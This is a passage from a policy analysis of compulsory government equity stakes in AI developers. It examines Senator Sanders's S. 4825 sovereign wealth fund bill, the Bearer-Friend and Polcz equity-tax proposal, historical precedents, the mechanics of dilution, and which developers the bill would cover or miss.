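*Swedish wage-earner funds* (Pontusson and Kuruvilla, 1992) found that the funds generally met their financial targets, whereas Westerberg found that they fell slightly short. Much of the difference arises because Pontusson and Kuruvilla's figures stop in 1989, before Swedish share prices fell. Both studies conclude that the funds gave workers little influence over companies.

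A centre-right government won power in 1991, and its first bill was to abolish the funds. It gave their money to research foundations and new investment companies, partly so that a later Social Democratic government couldn't bring the funds back. One of those companies, Bure, later invested in private hospitals and schools.

### Nine quantum computing companies

On 21 May 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced plans to give nine quantum computing companies $2.013 billion under the CHIPS Act, the law behind the Intel grants. As a condition of the funding, it would take a minority stake in each company, without control.

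IBM would get $1 billion for a new subsidiary that makes quantum chips, and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries would get $375 million. Six smaller companies would get up to $100 million each, and a seventh, Diraq, up to $38 million. Officials described the seven as a portfolio, chosen to cover several competing ways of building a quantum computer.

The stakes would be passive, according to Quantum Computing Report's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes $2 Billion CHIPS Investment*, and the letters the companies signed were non-binding. The parties were still negotiating the final terms in June, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Signs $2.01 Billion Letters of Intent for Nine Quantum Firms*.

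The deals left out IonQ and Google, two of the best-known American developers. This matters much less than it would for a safety rule, because a government can spread research money widely without funding everyone.

Tax law professor Avi-Yonah treats the deals as a precedent for AI in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, arguing that if the government is going to control quantum computing companies, it should also get a golden share in the leading AI developers. But the announced stakes don't give the government control of the quantum companies, so they are a better precedent for investing in AI developers than for governing them.

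### What made wide coverage possible?

The table compares the four cases. The column on Sweden covers the funds that parliament created, not Meidner's original plan.

| | US banks, 2008 | Chinese internet companies | Swedish funds | US quantum companies, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the state chose companies | Importance to the financial system | News, video and social media | The funds picked investments | A spread of technologies |
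| How the state got its shares | Cash, plus strong pressure from regulators | Small purchases, backed by power over licences and content | Market purchases, paid for by a compulsory tax | Grants on condition of a stake |
| Main rights | Dividends and limits on pay; almost no votes | Often a director and a say over content | Up to 8 percent of the votes per fund | Minority stake without control |
| Who stayed out | Foreign banks and most small ones | Companies outside media | Companies the funds didn't buy into | IonQ, Google and others |
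| How long it lasted | The first five repaid in eight months | Still in use | 1984 to 1991 | Final terms not settled in June 2026 |

The Chinese system was the most compulsory, because the internet regulator ordered news services to adopt it. Sweden forced companies to pay a tax, but the funds bought shares only from willing sellers. The American banks faced heavy pressure, and it is unclear what would have happened to one that refused. A quantum computing company could turn down the grant and keep all its shares.

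Outside China, governments took stakes in many companies partly by asking for little power over them. The best evidence comes from the banks. Lawson and Kulam report that Paulson's Treasury kept its pay limits narrow for fear that tougher ones would discourage banks from joining. When Congress tightened the limits, the big banks hurried to repay, and the new rules may also have kept some smaller banks from applying. Recovering markets also helped the banks leave, so the pay limits can't fully explain the repayments.

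A financial crisis could give the US government a similar opening in AI. If investors suddenly stopped funding AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic might be glad to sell the government shares, but Google could keep paying for its models out of its advertising income. In 2008 officials could press even strong banks to sell shares because every bank had a powerful regulator and a panic threatened them all. No federal agency has that kind of power over AI developers.

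Some governments have forced private companies to give up part of their business. Zambia took 51 percent of its two big copper-mining groups in 1970, and Libya took 51 percent of most foreign oil companies' operations there in 1973. Those companies could not take the copper or oil with them if they left. An AI developer depends on staff, chips and models, which are much easier to move.

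## How would a compulsory tax paid in shares work?

A company pays an equity tax by issuing its own shares to the state instead of paying cash. In 1981, Sweden's Social Democrats gave up a similar idea, which was to make companies issue shares to public funds. Two American law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, proposed an equity tax on AI developers in 2025, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much stronger version in Congress in June 2026.

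### Why collect shares instead of cash?

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz start with four harms they connect with generative AI. Developers trained their models on people's work without permission. AI may also destroy many jobs, repeat human prejudices and concentrate wealth in a few companies. The professors argue that a public stake would give people some compensation and a voice in how the companies behave.

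Supporters of the tax prefer shares to cash partly because of timing. A young technology company often loses money for years and pays no income tax until it makes a profit, by which time it may dominate its market. Its shares can be worth billions long before then. A tax paid in shares takes part of that value at once, and the company doesn't have to find cash.

An equity tax also reaches investors whom the US government has trouble taxing. If a Saudi state fund owns part of an American developer, issuing new shares to the government reduces the fund's percentage along with every other shareholder's. In a newspaper article that Avi-Yonah quotes, the two professors add that a company could no longer report high earnings to shareholders and none to the tax office, because the government would be one of the shareholders.

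Paying in something other than money is unusual but not new. In 1929 the US Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax collected in oyster shells. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave people suing the facial-recognition company Clearview AI a 23 percent stake in it. But Clearview agreed to that settlement, so it is a better precedent for paying in shares than for forcing a company to do so.

### Three ways to design the shares

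The government could take the same kinds of shares a company already has, in the same proportions. Companies know how to issue these, and other investors with identical shares would have a reason to resist attempts to cheat the government. But the government's influence would vary with each company's share classes, and it would also own part of businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

Alternatively, each company could move its AI business into a separate entity and give the government shares in that. The public's stake would then cover only AI, and Congress could set the same terms for every company. This design would also work better for developers that are partly nonprofit. But the parent company could drain value from the new entity, for example by charging it high fees, and there might be no other outside shareholders to object.

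Congress could also create a standard class of share, with fixed rights to votes, board seats and profits, and require every developer to issue it. Partnerships and other businesses without ordinary shares would need a different version. This is probably the most useful design for a government that cares mainly about safety, because Congress could attach a right to see test results. Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe all three designs without choosing one.

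### A small stake, taken once

The professors don't name a tax rate, but they rule out giving the government a controlling stake. They want a rate high enough to give the public a real voice and compensate workers and creators, but low enough to keep private investors interested, and they admit that these aims conflict.

Under the proposal, each company would pay the tax only once, because even a small tax repeated every year would eventually give the government control. Meidner's plan would have given Swedish union funds control of companies in this way. A company that later left the AI business would not get its shares back.

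The government could give the shares directly to citizens, who would see the benefit clearly. But millions of people with a few shares each would have little influence, so the professors think a public fund, run by an appointed or elected board, would be better at governing the companies. The fund would keep the shares, borrow against them if it needed cash, and spend its income on public services or payments to households.

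### What Senator Sanders's bill would do

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require a company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI to issue enough new shares to give the government 50 percent of every class. The law would take effect 90 days after enactment.

The company would have to pay the tax in newly issued shares, not shares it had bought back from investors. This would apply even if its charter limited the number of shares or required shareholders to approve new ones. The law would override any objection from Anthropic's founders.

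Anthropic, for example, would have to give the government a second copy of both the founders' Class F share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's Class T share. The founders would then presumably split their votes equally with the government, and the trust would share its power to choose most of the directors. The bill has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the government and the trust about whom to elect.

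A company that issued too few shares would face a penalty designed to raise the government's stake to 60 percent. This gives founders a strong reason to comply, because those who refused to give up half of the company would lose control of it. Read literally, the wording adds this penalty to the unpaid tax, so a company that issued no shares could owe the government a stake of about 71 percent, which may be harsher than Sanders intended. The $1 million penalty for failing to file a tax return is trivial for companies of this size.

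Large business customers would have to report what they spend on AI products and services, to help officials find companies that should pay the tax. The professors had also suggested this.

### Who would run the fund

The shares would go into a trust fund managed by a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI. Its seven members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One member would represent labour, one would represent public safety or national security, and three would have experience in managing large funds, AI and privacy. The other two would be the chair and vice-chair.

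Members of the commission could not own shares in the companies or have worked for one in the previous two years, and they could not take a job with one for five years afterwards. The commission would vote the government's shares and elect as many directors to each company's board as those votes allowed. It would have to publish its votes at least every three months. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, which could easily conflict.

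Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, compare the commission to the Federal Reserve and expect it to protect the fund from political pressure. It may offer less protection than they expect. The president would nominate four members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. A party that held the presidency and both chambers of Congress would therefore control every nomination, although only four of the seven members could belong to it.

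### How dilution works

Suppose a company has N shares and the state wants a fraction f of the company after the new shares exist. If the company issues S new shares, the state's fraction is S/(N + S). Setting this equal to f and solving for S gives:

S = N × f/(1 − f)

To give the government a 50 percent stake, a company has to issue as many new shares as it already has. For a 5 percent stake, it issues new shares equal to about 5.3 percent of its existing ones. The table shows the results for a company with 100 shares.

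| State's stake | New shares the company must issue | What is left of an existing 10 percent stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 5.3 | 9.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 11.1 | 9 percent |
| 25 percent | 33.3 | 7.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 100 | 5 percent |
| 60 percent | 150 | 4 percent |

Existing shareholders keep all their shares, but each share becomes a claim on a smaller part of the company. Oak, the imaginary developer worth $800 billion, might have 100 shares worth $8 billion each. After a 50 percent tax, it would have 200 shares worth $4 billion each, assuming the tax didn't change the company's value. A founder with ten shares would still have ten, but they would be worth $40 billion instead of $80 billion.

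The government would also continue to collect corporate income tax. At the current federal rate of 21 percent, a company with $100 of taxable profit would pay $21 in tax, and the fund's shares would entitle it to half of the remaining $79, bringing the government's total claim to $60.50. Avi-Yonah describes an earlier idea by the economist Dean Baker that would avoid this double claim by replacing the corporate income tax with a government stake of the same percentage.

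### The tax on later share sales

The government's half would otherwise shrink whenever the company sold new shares to someone else. To prevent this, the bill imposes a further tax on every later issue. If Oak sold 20 new shares to an investor after paying the first tax, it would have to give the government another 20. Oak would then have 240 shares, and the investor would own 8.3 percent of the company. Without the tax, Oak would have 120 shares, and the investor's 20 would be 16.7 percent.

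This rule also covers shares that employees receive as pay, including those from awards made before the law passed. A developer that gave its engineers 1 percent of the company in new shares would have to give the government the same amount.

The government's stake could rise above 50 percent, although American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis of the bill, describes it as permanently fixed at that level. If Oak bought back 20 of the 100 privately held shares, the government would own 100 of the remaining 180, or 55.6 percent. It could then win any ordinary shareholder vote by itself, so directors who wanted to keep the company out of government control would have to avoid large buybacks.

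### Would the tax choke investment?

The usual objection is that investors won't fund a company if the government will take half of it. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the bill a war on building start-ups. Most start-ups earn far less than $200 million a year and would owe nothing at first. But their investors hope for the rare one that grows very large, and the tax would halve their share of that company.

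A tax on existing shares does less damage to future investment than it may seem, as long as investors believe it won't happen again. Oak has already built its data centres, and the tax leaves it with the same chips, staff and cash. The further tax on new shares is much more harmful, because it applies to money investors haven't yet decided to invest.

Suppose Oak has paid the first tax, so private shareholders and the government each own $400 billion of it. Oak now wants to raise $100 billion by selling new shares and spend the money on a data centre that would add $150 billion to the company's value. That would normally be a good project. Oak would be worth $950 billion afterwards, and the government would still own half, or $475 billion. The new investors would insist on shares worth the $100 billion they paid. That would leave $375 billion for the existing private shareholders, who would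 be $25 billion worse off and so have good reason to oppose the project.

Existing shareholders would gain only if the data centre added more than $200 billion, or twice its cost. In general, a project financed with new shares has to be worth more than 1/(1 − f) times its cost, where f is the tax rate. At a rate of 5 percent, the threshold is about 1.05 times the cost, which would rule out very few projects.

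Oak could avoid the problem by paying for the data centre out of its own cash or by borrowing. The government would then bear half the cost and get half the benefit, and any project worth more than its cost would make both sides richer. So the tax would push developers towards debt, which makes them more likely to fail if revenue falls short. The tax would be hardest on developers that depend on selling shares. Google's AI business would become one of them, because the bill would separate it from the company's advertising income.

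Congress could fix most of this by exempting shares that a company sells for cash at the market price. In the example of the 20 new shares, the government's stake would then fall to about 45 percent. The government could also pay for its half of each new issue, as any other investor would, but with taxpayers' money.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that an equity tax could slow AI, because dilution would make investors less willing to fund AI development and the public's representatives might delay some kinds of it. They reply that neither effect seems comparable to the harm AI is already doing. They also think the potential profits are large enough for investment to survive the tax, and note that some scholars believe the tax system already subsidises AI. They also cite DeepSeek, which built a very good model in a country where the government is heavily involved in business. This is a weak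 example, because DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026, long after the success they describe.

Their reply is much more convincing for the small, single tax they proposed than for the Sanders bill. Investors might well tolerate losing 5 percent. But a rule that makes a project earn back twice its cost would probably stop many projects that both the companies and the public want.

Some supporters would welcome a slowdown. Senator Sanders says in a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". But a shortage of money is a crude way to make AI safer, because it would hold back a careful developer as much as a reckless one and might lead a struggling company to spend less on testing.

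### Where would the annual payments come from?

Each year, Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value, less the fund's running costs, on direct payments to Americans and services such as health care, education and housing. In his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each person in the country.

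At their valuations in July 2026, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together have been worth about $0.9 trillion. Most of the estimated $7 trillion would therefore have to come from other companies the bill covers, such as chipmakers and data-centre owners. The estimate assumes that these companies' share prices wouldn't fall when investors learned of the tax.

A harder problem is turning $350 billion worth of shares into cash. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies don't usually pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money and would eventually run out if it kept selling. He considers a golden share that would let the government demand a dividend, but objects that this would go beyond the ordinary shareholder rights that Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on. The government could instead collect more shares every year, but he argues that this would dilute private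 owners even when the company made no profit, and might leave them with almost nothing.

Selling the shares would also be difficult. Under the bill, no payment from the fund "shall require the sale" of its shares, so Congress couldn't force the commission to sell, though the commission might still be free to sell some voluntarily. The bill doesn't guarantee the annual payment either. It authorises Congress to spend the money, but Congress would still have to pass a spending law, and the fund would need some cash.

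If the cash came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive the other half. By comparison, AI-related investment in the United States is likely to be close to $600 billion in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The companies could hardly pay such dividends and keep building at the current rate. The commission might not be able to make them pay anyway, since it couldn't pass a resolution with only half of the votes.

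In Bearer-Friend and Polcz's original article, the fund would not trade its shares, but they now suggest that it could sell some regularly without losing its influence, because it would start with so many. If it sold 5 percent of its holding each year and received no new shares, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent in ten years and to less than 25 percent in 14. The fund could still grow in value if share prices rose by more than 5 percent a year. But it would need buyers for $350 billion of shares in the first year, about four times what Alphabet was raising from investors in June 2026.

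Borrowing against the shares would let the government keep its votes and pay households immediately, but it would undermine Sanders's claim that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. If the government borrowed $350 billion a year and AI shares then crashed, it would still owe the debt. Even without borrowing, a halving of share prices would cut a $1,000 payment to households to $500. The Congressional Research Service notes that US share prices were historically high in August 2026, and that investment booms around new technologies have often ended in sharp falls.

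Alaska's public fund, one of Sanders's models, has also made uneven payments, from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports an objection to the comparison from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He points out that Alaska and Norway built their funds with revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas the US government doesn't own the AI companies. Oil revenue also arrives as cash that a fund can spread across many industries, while the Sanders fund would hold shares in a single industry.

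The bill also bans using the fund's money to rescue failing companies. But it wouldn't stop Congress from paying for a rescue with other money, and a government that owned half the industry would have a stronger financial reason to do so.

A smaller tax would avoid many of these problems but raise much less. The Fulcrum reports a calculation by *The Economist* for a fund that starts with about $55 billion. If the fund grew by 10 percent a year for a decade and then paid out 4 percent, each American would get about $20 a year. So if the tax rate were low enough to leave investment mostly unharmed, the main benefit of an equity tax would have to be the public's influence over the companies.

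### The bill's prospects

Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, on 18 June 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that no other senator had officially signed on, and in August the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed Sanders as the only sponsor and showed no further action. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

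The idea of public ownership has more support than the bill. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, Sam Altman told Sanders that he agreed in principle with some public ownership of AI companies, but not with a 50 percent stake. They warn that the voluntary deals Altman and Trump prefer could leave the public with non-voting shares, on terms that a later administration could undo. If Congress doesn't pass S. 4825 before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

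## Which AI developers would a compulsory stake miss?

Senator Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would reach nearly every leading American AI developer of late 2026. Among domestic developers, it would mainly miss laboratories that train powerful models before they sell much. It would also take a half stake in many companies that have never trained a frontier model.

### Four fields and a sales test

The U.S. Senate bill taxes "any corporation or partnership" that takes in more than $200 million a year from one or more of four fields:

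- **AI data centres.** This means sites that develop or run AI models at scale. It also means any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has liquid cooling or a very dense power supply.
- **AI computing hardware.** This covers chips, computers, network equipment and storage for those sites, or for training and running models at scale.
- **AI services.** A company provides these if it develops, distributes or sells a model that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.
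- **Advanced robotics.** These are machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial work at least partly on their own.

A company can owe the tax for working in just one of the covered fields. The compute threshold applies only to AI services, so a developer whose models all fall below it could still owe the tax because it runs a large data centre.

The bill adds together the receipts of companies under common control, which generally means the same owners hold more than half of each. So a developer can't avoid the stake by splitting into five companies with receipts of $150 million each. Research also counts as a business, even if it hasn't yet produced anything to sell.

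The test counts only receipts from the four fields, so Reason's critical article, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, overstates its scope by describing it as counting money from all sources. But the bill covers any business with activities "related to" those fields, which could include a builder of data centres or a power company that supplies them. The Treasury would have to write rules to narrow this.

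### Applying the rule to today's developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have sales many times higher than the test requires. OpenAI's revenue was US$10 billion in the third quarter, and it has put off a stock market listing until 2027 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Anthropic reports $17 billion for the same quarter, and its shares began trading in November. The other large developers belong to groups with much bigger businesses. The July round-up of new models in *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) includes Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX.

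| Developer | Legal form and owners | Revenue | Would it owe the tax? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, privately held; a nonprofit foundation controls it | $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, now listed | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Division of Google, whose parent is the listed company Alphabet | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year for the group, mostly from advertising | Yes, after a split |
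| Meta | Listed company that builds models in-house | More than $200 billion a year, nearly all from advertising | Yes, but on how much of the company is unclear |
| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX | Billions of dollars a year for SpaceX as a whole | Almost certainly, after a split |
| Microsoft | Listed company; also a large shareholder in OpenAI | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year for the group | Yes, after a split |
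| Amazon | Listed company; also an investor in Anthropic | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year for the group | Yes, after a split |
| Safe Superintelligence | Private company; Nvidia is an investor | No product in July 2026 | No |

Meta is the awkward case among the big companies because it gives away its AI assistant in apps funded by advertising, so its sales of "AI services" could look small. But its data centres easily fit the definition, and its advertising business depends on them.

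### Companies that build no frontier model

Reason lists Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies that would have to give up a stake, and the American Action Forum expects the bill to reach well beyond the industry's leaders. The bill's wording supports them. A maker of self-driving tractors could owe half of its robotics business, and the second test for data centres doesn't mention AI, so a big liquid-cooled site for weather forecasting or cryptocurrency might count.

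This makes sense if the purpose is to raise money. Eight companies with large AI activities, including Nvidia, Apple, Broadcom and Micron, make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of these stakes would do little for safety. Owning half of Dell, for example, would give the government no say over how anyone trains or tests a model. Nvidia may be an exception, because a part-owner of the main supplier of AI chips could try to influence which developers get them.

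### A laboratory with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI had no product when Nvidia took a substantial stake in it, and that SSI expected to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. In late August, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion and suggested that its first product might be close.

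Money from investors doesn't count as receipts, so Safe Superintelligence would owe no tax. Interest on spare cash, which would come to $280 million a year on $7 billion at 4 percent, probably doesn't count either, because the bill counts only receipts from the AI business.

The state would have no owner's rights during the period when it might most want them. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a developer can lose control of one that it uses only for its own research. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think any dangerous properties in models will probably develop during training. But a laboratory without customers can't take business from developers that delay a release, so it puts less commercial pressure on them than Cedar, Elm and Oak put on Ash and Birch in the earlier example.

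A compulsory stake would also miss, for a while, a new developer that does sell its models. Suppose a start-up called Fir spends two years training a model, releases it on 1 October and earns $50 million a month. It takes in $150 million by the end of the year, which is below the $200 million threshold. In the next calendar year it passes the threshold at the start of May. The tax can take up to 90 days to take effect, so the government might not become an owner until about the beginning of August, ten months after the release and almost three years after Fir began training. If officials wait for the full year's accounts before applying the test, the government becomes an owner about 18 months after the release.

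The line also gives owners a strong reason to keep sales below it. If Fir is worth $20 billion, raising sales from $199 million to $201 million costs its existing owners $10 billion. A fast-growing company couldn't hold its sales down for long without losing customers to competitors, but a laboratory that cares mainly about research could easily do so by using its best model internally and selling very little. That would be bad for safety, because outsiders learn a lot about a model's flaws once they can use it.

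### Finding the sellers

Large business customers would have to file reports naming the companies that sold them AI products and services. According to the U.S. Senate summary, this applies to purchases of more than $25 million a year, but the bill itself uses a tax-law figure that rises with inflation and was a little over $30 million in 2026.

These reports would reveal a company that sells a lot to a few large customers. They might miss a developer with 300 customers paying $1 million each, or one that sells cheap subscriptions to millions of people, but those companies would be hard to overlook anyway. The reports wouldn't reveal a laboratory that has no customers. To find one, officials would need to know who is buying or renting large numbers of chips, and sellers of chips and computing power would be better placed to tell them.

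### A nonprofit without shares

The tax takes half of a developer's "equity interests", which the bill defines as stock in a corporation or a share in the capital or profits of a partnership. A nonprofit corporation normally has neither, so the tax would take nothing from it even if it earned $1 billion a year from a frontier model.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz say one advantage of an equity tax over an income tax is that it can reach tax-exempt organisations. The Sanders bill lacks this advantage because it doesn't require a nonprofit to create an entity with shares.

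For now, the gap for nonprofits is small in practice. OpenAI's foundation is a nonprofit, but it controls a company with stock, which the bill covers. An existing company couldn't easily become a nonprofit, because its investors would have to give up their shares. The gap would matter more if a rich donor, a university or a group of companies funded a new nonprofit laboratory.

### Capable models below the compute threshold

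Developers often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses at a time by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the bill's threshold, although V3 was one of the best downloadable models in the world. An American developer with a similar model would not be providing "AI services" under the bill. It would owe the tax only if another part of its business qualified, such as its own large data centre.

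Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1 reasons at length before answering and does better when it has more time, which uses computing power after training has finished. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many much larger models at mathematics and coding. They say o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a California bill.

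The operations are also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include operations used to generate artificial training data, or those used in a failed run that engineers had to restart. A similar problem arises when one company builds on another's model. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* reports that the American company Cognition trained a coding model on top of one that the Chinese developer Moonshot had published. S. 4825 has no rule on whether Cognition would have to count Moonshot's operations as well as its own.

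To account for better training methods, the bill requires the Treasury, working with the Commerce Department, to adjust the threshold each year so that it stays equivalent to 10²⁵ operations at the time the law passed. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. By then it would cover a model trained with as much compute as V3.

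This correction is sensible, but it keeps the threshold at a fixed level of ability while the most advanced models improve. After several years, the threshold would cover many ordinary models as well as the most dangerous ones. The $200 million test would still exclude small companies.

### When anyone can download the model

A developer that publishes its model's weights and earns little from the model stays below the sales threshold, even if millions of people use the model. The bill may instead cover companies that earn money by running the model for customers, because it applies to distributing models as well as developing them. The government could then own half of a cloud company that hosts the model but no share of the laboratory that decides how to train the next version.

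If the government did own half of the laboratory, its directors could still only argue against publishing the next model.

### Splitting Google in 90 days

The government's stake is supposed to cover only a company's AI business. The bill therefore requires structural separation, a legal order to split one line of business from the others. Within 90 days, the AI company would have to:

- stop doing any other kind of business
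- hold no shares in other businesses and lend them no money
- have no owner that is in another business
- share no directors or senior officers with companies outside AI
- leave any joint venture with them.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, would oversee the split.

It would be very hard to decide which parts of Google to split off as its AI business. Google's Gemini models help answer search queries and create advertisements, and its cloud business sells access to them. If the AI business includes everything that relies on Google's AI data centres, it includes search and advertising, and the government would get half of almost the whole company.

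On a narrower reading, the AI business would consist of DeepMind, Google's AI chips, the data centres and the part of the cloud business that sells AI. Google would move these into a new company. Alphabet couldn't keep the new company's shares, since it would still own an advertising business, so it would probably distribute them to its own shareholders. The new company would then issue an equal number of new shares to the government. The old Google could pay to use Gemini in its search engine, but could no longer fund DeepMind's research from its profits.

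The old Google might also want to build its own models again. If it hired researchers and trained a new one for search, the revenue would come from advertising, so lawyers could argue for years about whether its second laboratory had passed $200 million in AI receipts.

Ninety days is far too short for any of this. The American telephone company AT&T agreed in January 1982 to break itself up and took about two years to do it, even though its local telephone companies were already separate businesses in many ways. The bill is also unclear about what happens if Google misses the deadline. One clause delays the tax until the split is complete, while the next makes the separated company liable for it after the 90 days, even though that company might not exist yet.

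The rule about owners would be a problem for companies that only do AI. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each in November (Anthropic, 2026). Around the same time, Google bought about $10 billion of its stock and the chipmaker Broadcom bought about $1 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Both buyers have other businesses, so they would have to sell. Taken literally, the rule would also force out any bank or insurer that owned a single share, and a listed company can't choose who buys its stock. Congress would presumably limit the rule to owners with real control.

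### Moving the company abroad

The Center Square quotes critics who think the bill would drive AI companies offshore. The bill has rules against inversion, which means moving a company's legal home abroad while its owners or managers stay largely the same.

If a foreign company takes over a taxable American AI company, US tax law would still treat the foreign company as American in either of two situations:

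1. The old shareholders own more than half of the new company, by votes or by value, because of their old shares.
2. Managers run the whole group mainly from the United States, and at least a quarter of its employees, pay, assets or income is there. Any one of the four is enough.

If Anthropic set up an Irish parent company and its shareholders swapped their shares for shares in the parent, they would own all of it, so the first rule would apply. To avoid that rule by merging, Anthropic would need a foreign partner worth more than itself. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives Anthropic's value at the listing as $1.5 trillion, and very few foreign companies are worth that much. The merged group would also have to move its management or most of its activity out of the United States.

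The bill makes an exception for a group with substantial business in its new home country. Under the 2017 regulations that the bill adopts, the group must have at least a quarter of each of its employees, pay, assets and income there. DeepMind has many researchers in London, but a separated DeepMind would probably fail on assets and income. The Treasury could also raise the percentages.

These rules would stop most moves that exist only on paper. They're weaker against a young laboratory, because they apply only to a company that already owes the tax. Until a laboratory reaches $200 million in sales, the ordinary inversion rule applies, which generally treats the foreign company as American only if the old owners keep at least 80 percent of it. A laboratory with a real office abroad could bring in new investors for a quarter of the company and move its legal home before it has any sales.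 Safe Superintelligence, for example, already has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. The bill also wouldn't stop researchers from leaving an American developer and founding a new one in another country.

Moving an AI developer's operations abroad would be expensive. Staff would have to relocate, the company would need chips and electricity in the new country, and the US government could restrict exports of chips and models. But for owners who would otherwise lose half of a very valuable company, the move might be worth it.

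### The word "domestic"

The bill's definition covers "any corporation or partnership", without the word "domestic" that American tax laws normally use to limit a rule to American companies. As written, it could apply to Mistral in France or DeepSeek in China if their AI receipts passed $200 million.

A judge would probably still read the tax as limited to American companies. The rules on inversion treat a relocated company as American, and there would be no reason to do that if the tax already covered foreign ones. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the bill as covering the largest AI companies "in our country", and American courts presume that a law doesn't apply abroad unless Congress makes that clear.

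If a judge read it more broadly, the government would have a claim it could hardly enforce. A French court is unlikely to make Mistral issue half its stock to the US Treasury. Officials could try to seize Mistral's American assets, but Mistral might then leave the American market, and people could still download the models it had published.

An American subsidiary of Mistral would be a domestic corporation. If it sold enough, the narrow reading could also give the government half of that sales office but no stake in Mistral's laboratory in Paris. Congress could prevent both problems by adding the word "domestic" and exempting subsidiaries that only sell their parents' models.

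### A better test for safety

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger based instead on how much a company spends each year on AI research or computing power. They designed it for safety regulation, but a compulsory stake could use the same test. The table shows how the three tests would treat different companies.

| | More than $200 million a year in AI sales | A training run of 10²⁵ operations | High yearly spending on AI research and computing |
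| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Included | Included | Included |
| Safe Superintelligence | Left out until it sells enough | Included once it trains a big enough model | Included early |
| A small developer with very efficient methods | Left out until it sells enough | Left out unless officials lower the line in time | Probably left out |
| Dell | Included | Left out | Left out, if only spending on developing models counts |

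If the aim is safety, spending is the best test of which companies to include. A company has to spend money before it has a powerful model, so the government would learn of a new laboratory while there was still time to influence it. Accountants already track spending, and the test would leave out most companies that only sell hardware. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, five to ten American companies build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A threshold of about $500 million a year would probably include them and few others.

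Some laboratories get discounted computing power from an investor, so the spending test would have to count it at its market price. A developer close to the threshold would look for spending to cut, and safety research might be among the first cuts, which is a good reason to leave it out of the total. Very efficient developers could still fall below the threshold. Congress could let officials add a company whose model showed dangerous abilities in tests, although officials would first need to know that the model existed.

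A revenue test suits a government that wants income, but even for that purpose it takes effect late. The Sanders bill would apply only once a company reached $200 million in sales, so the government would lose some of the benefit of taxing a young company before it makes a profit.

### Developers in other countries

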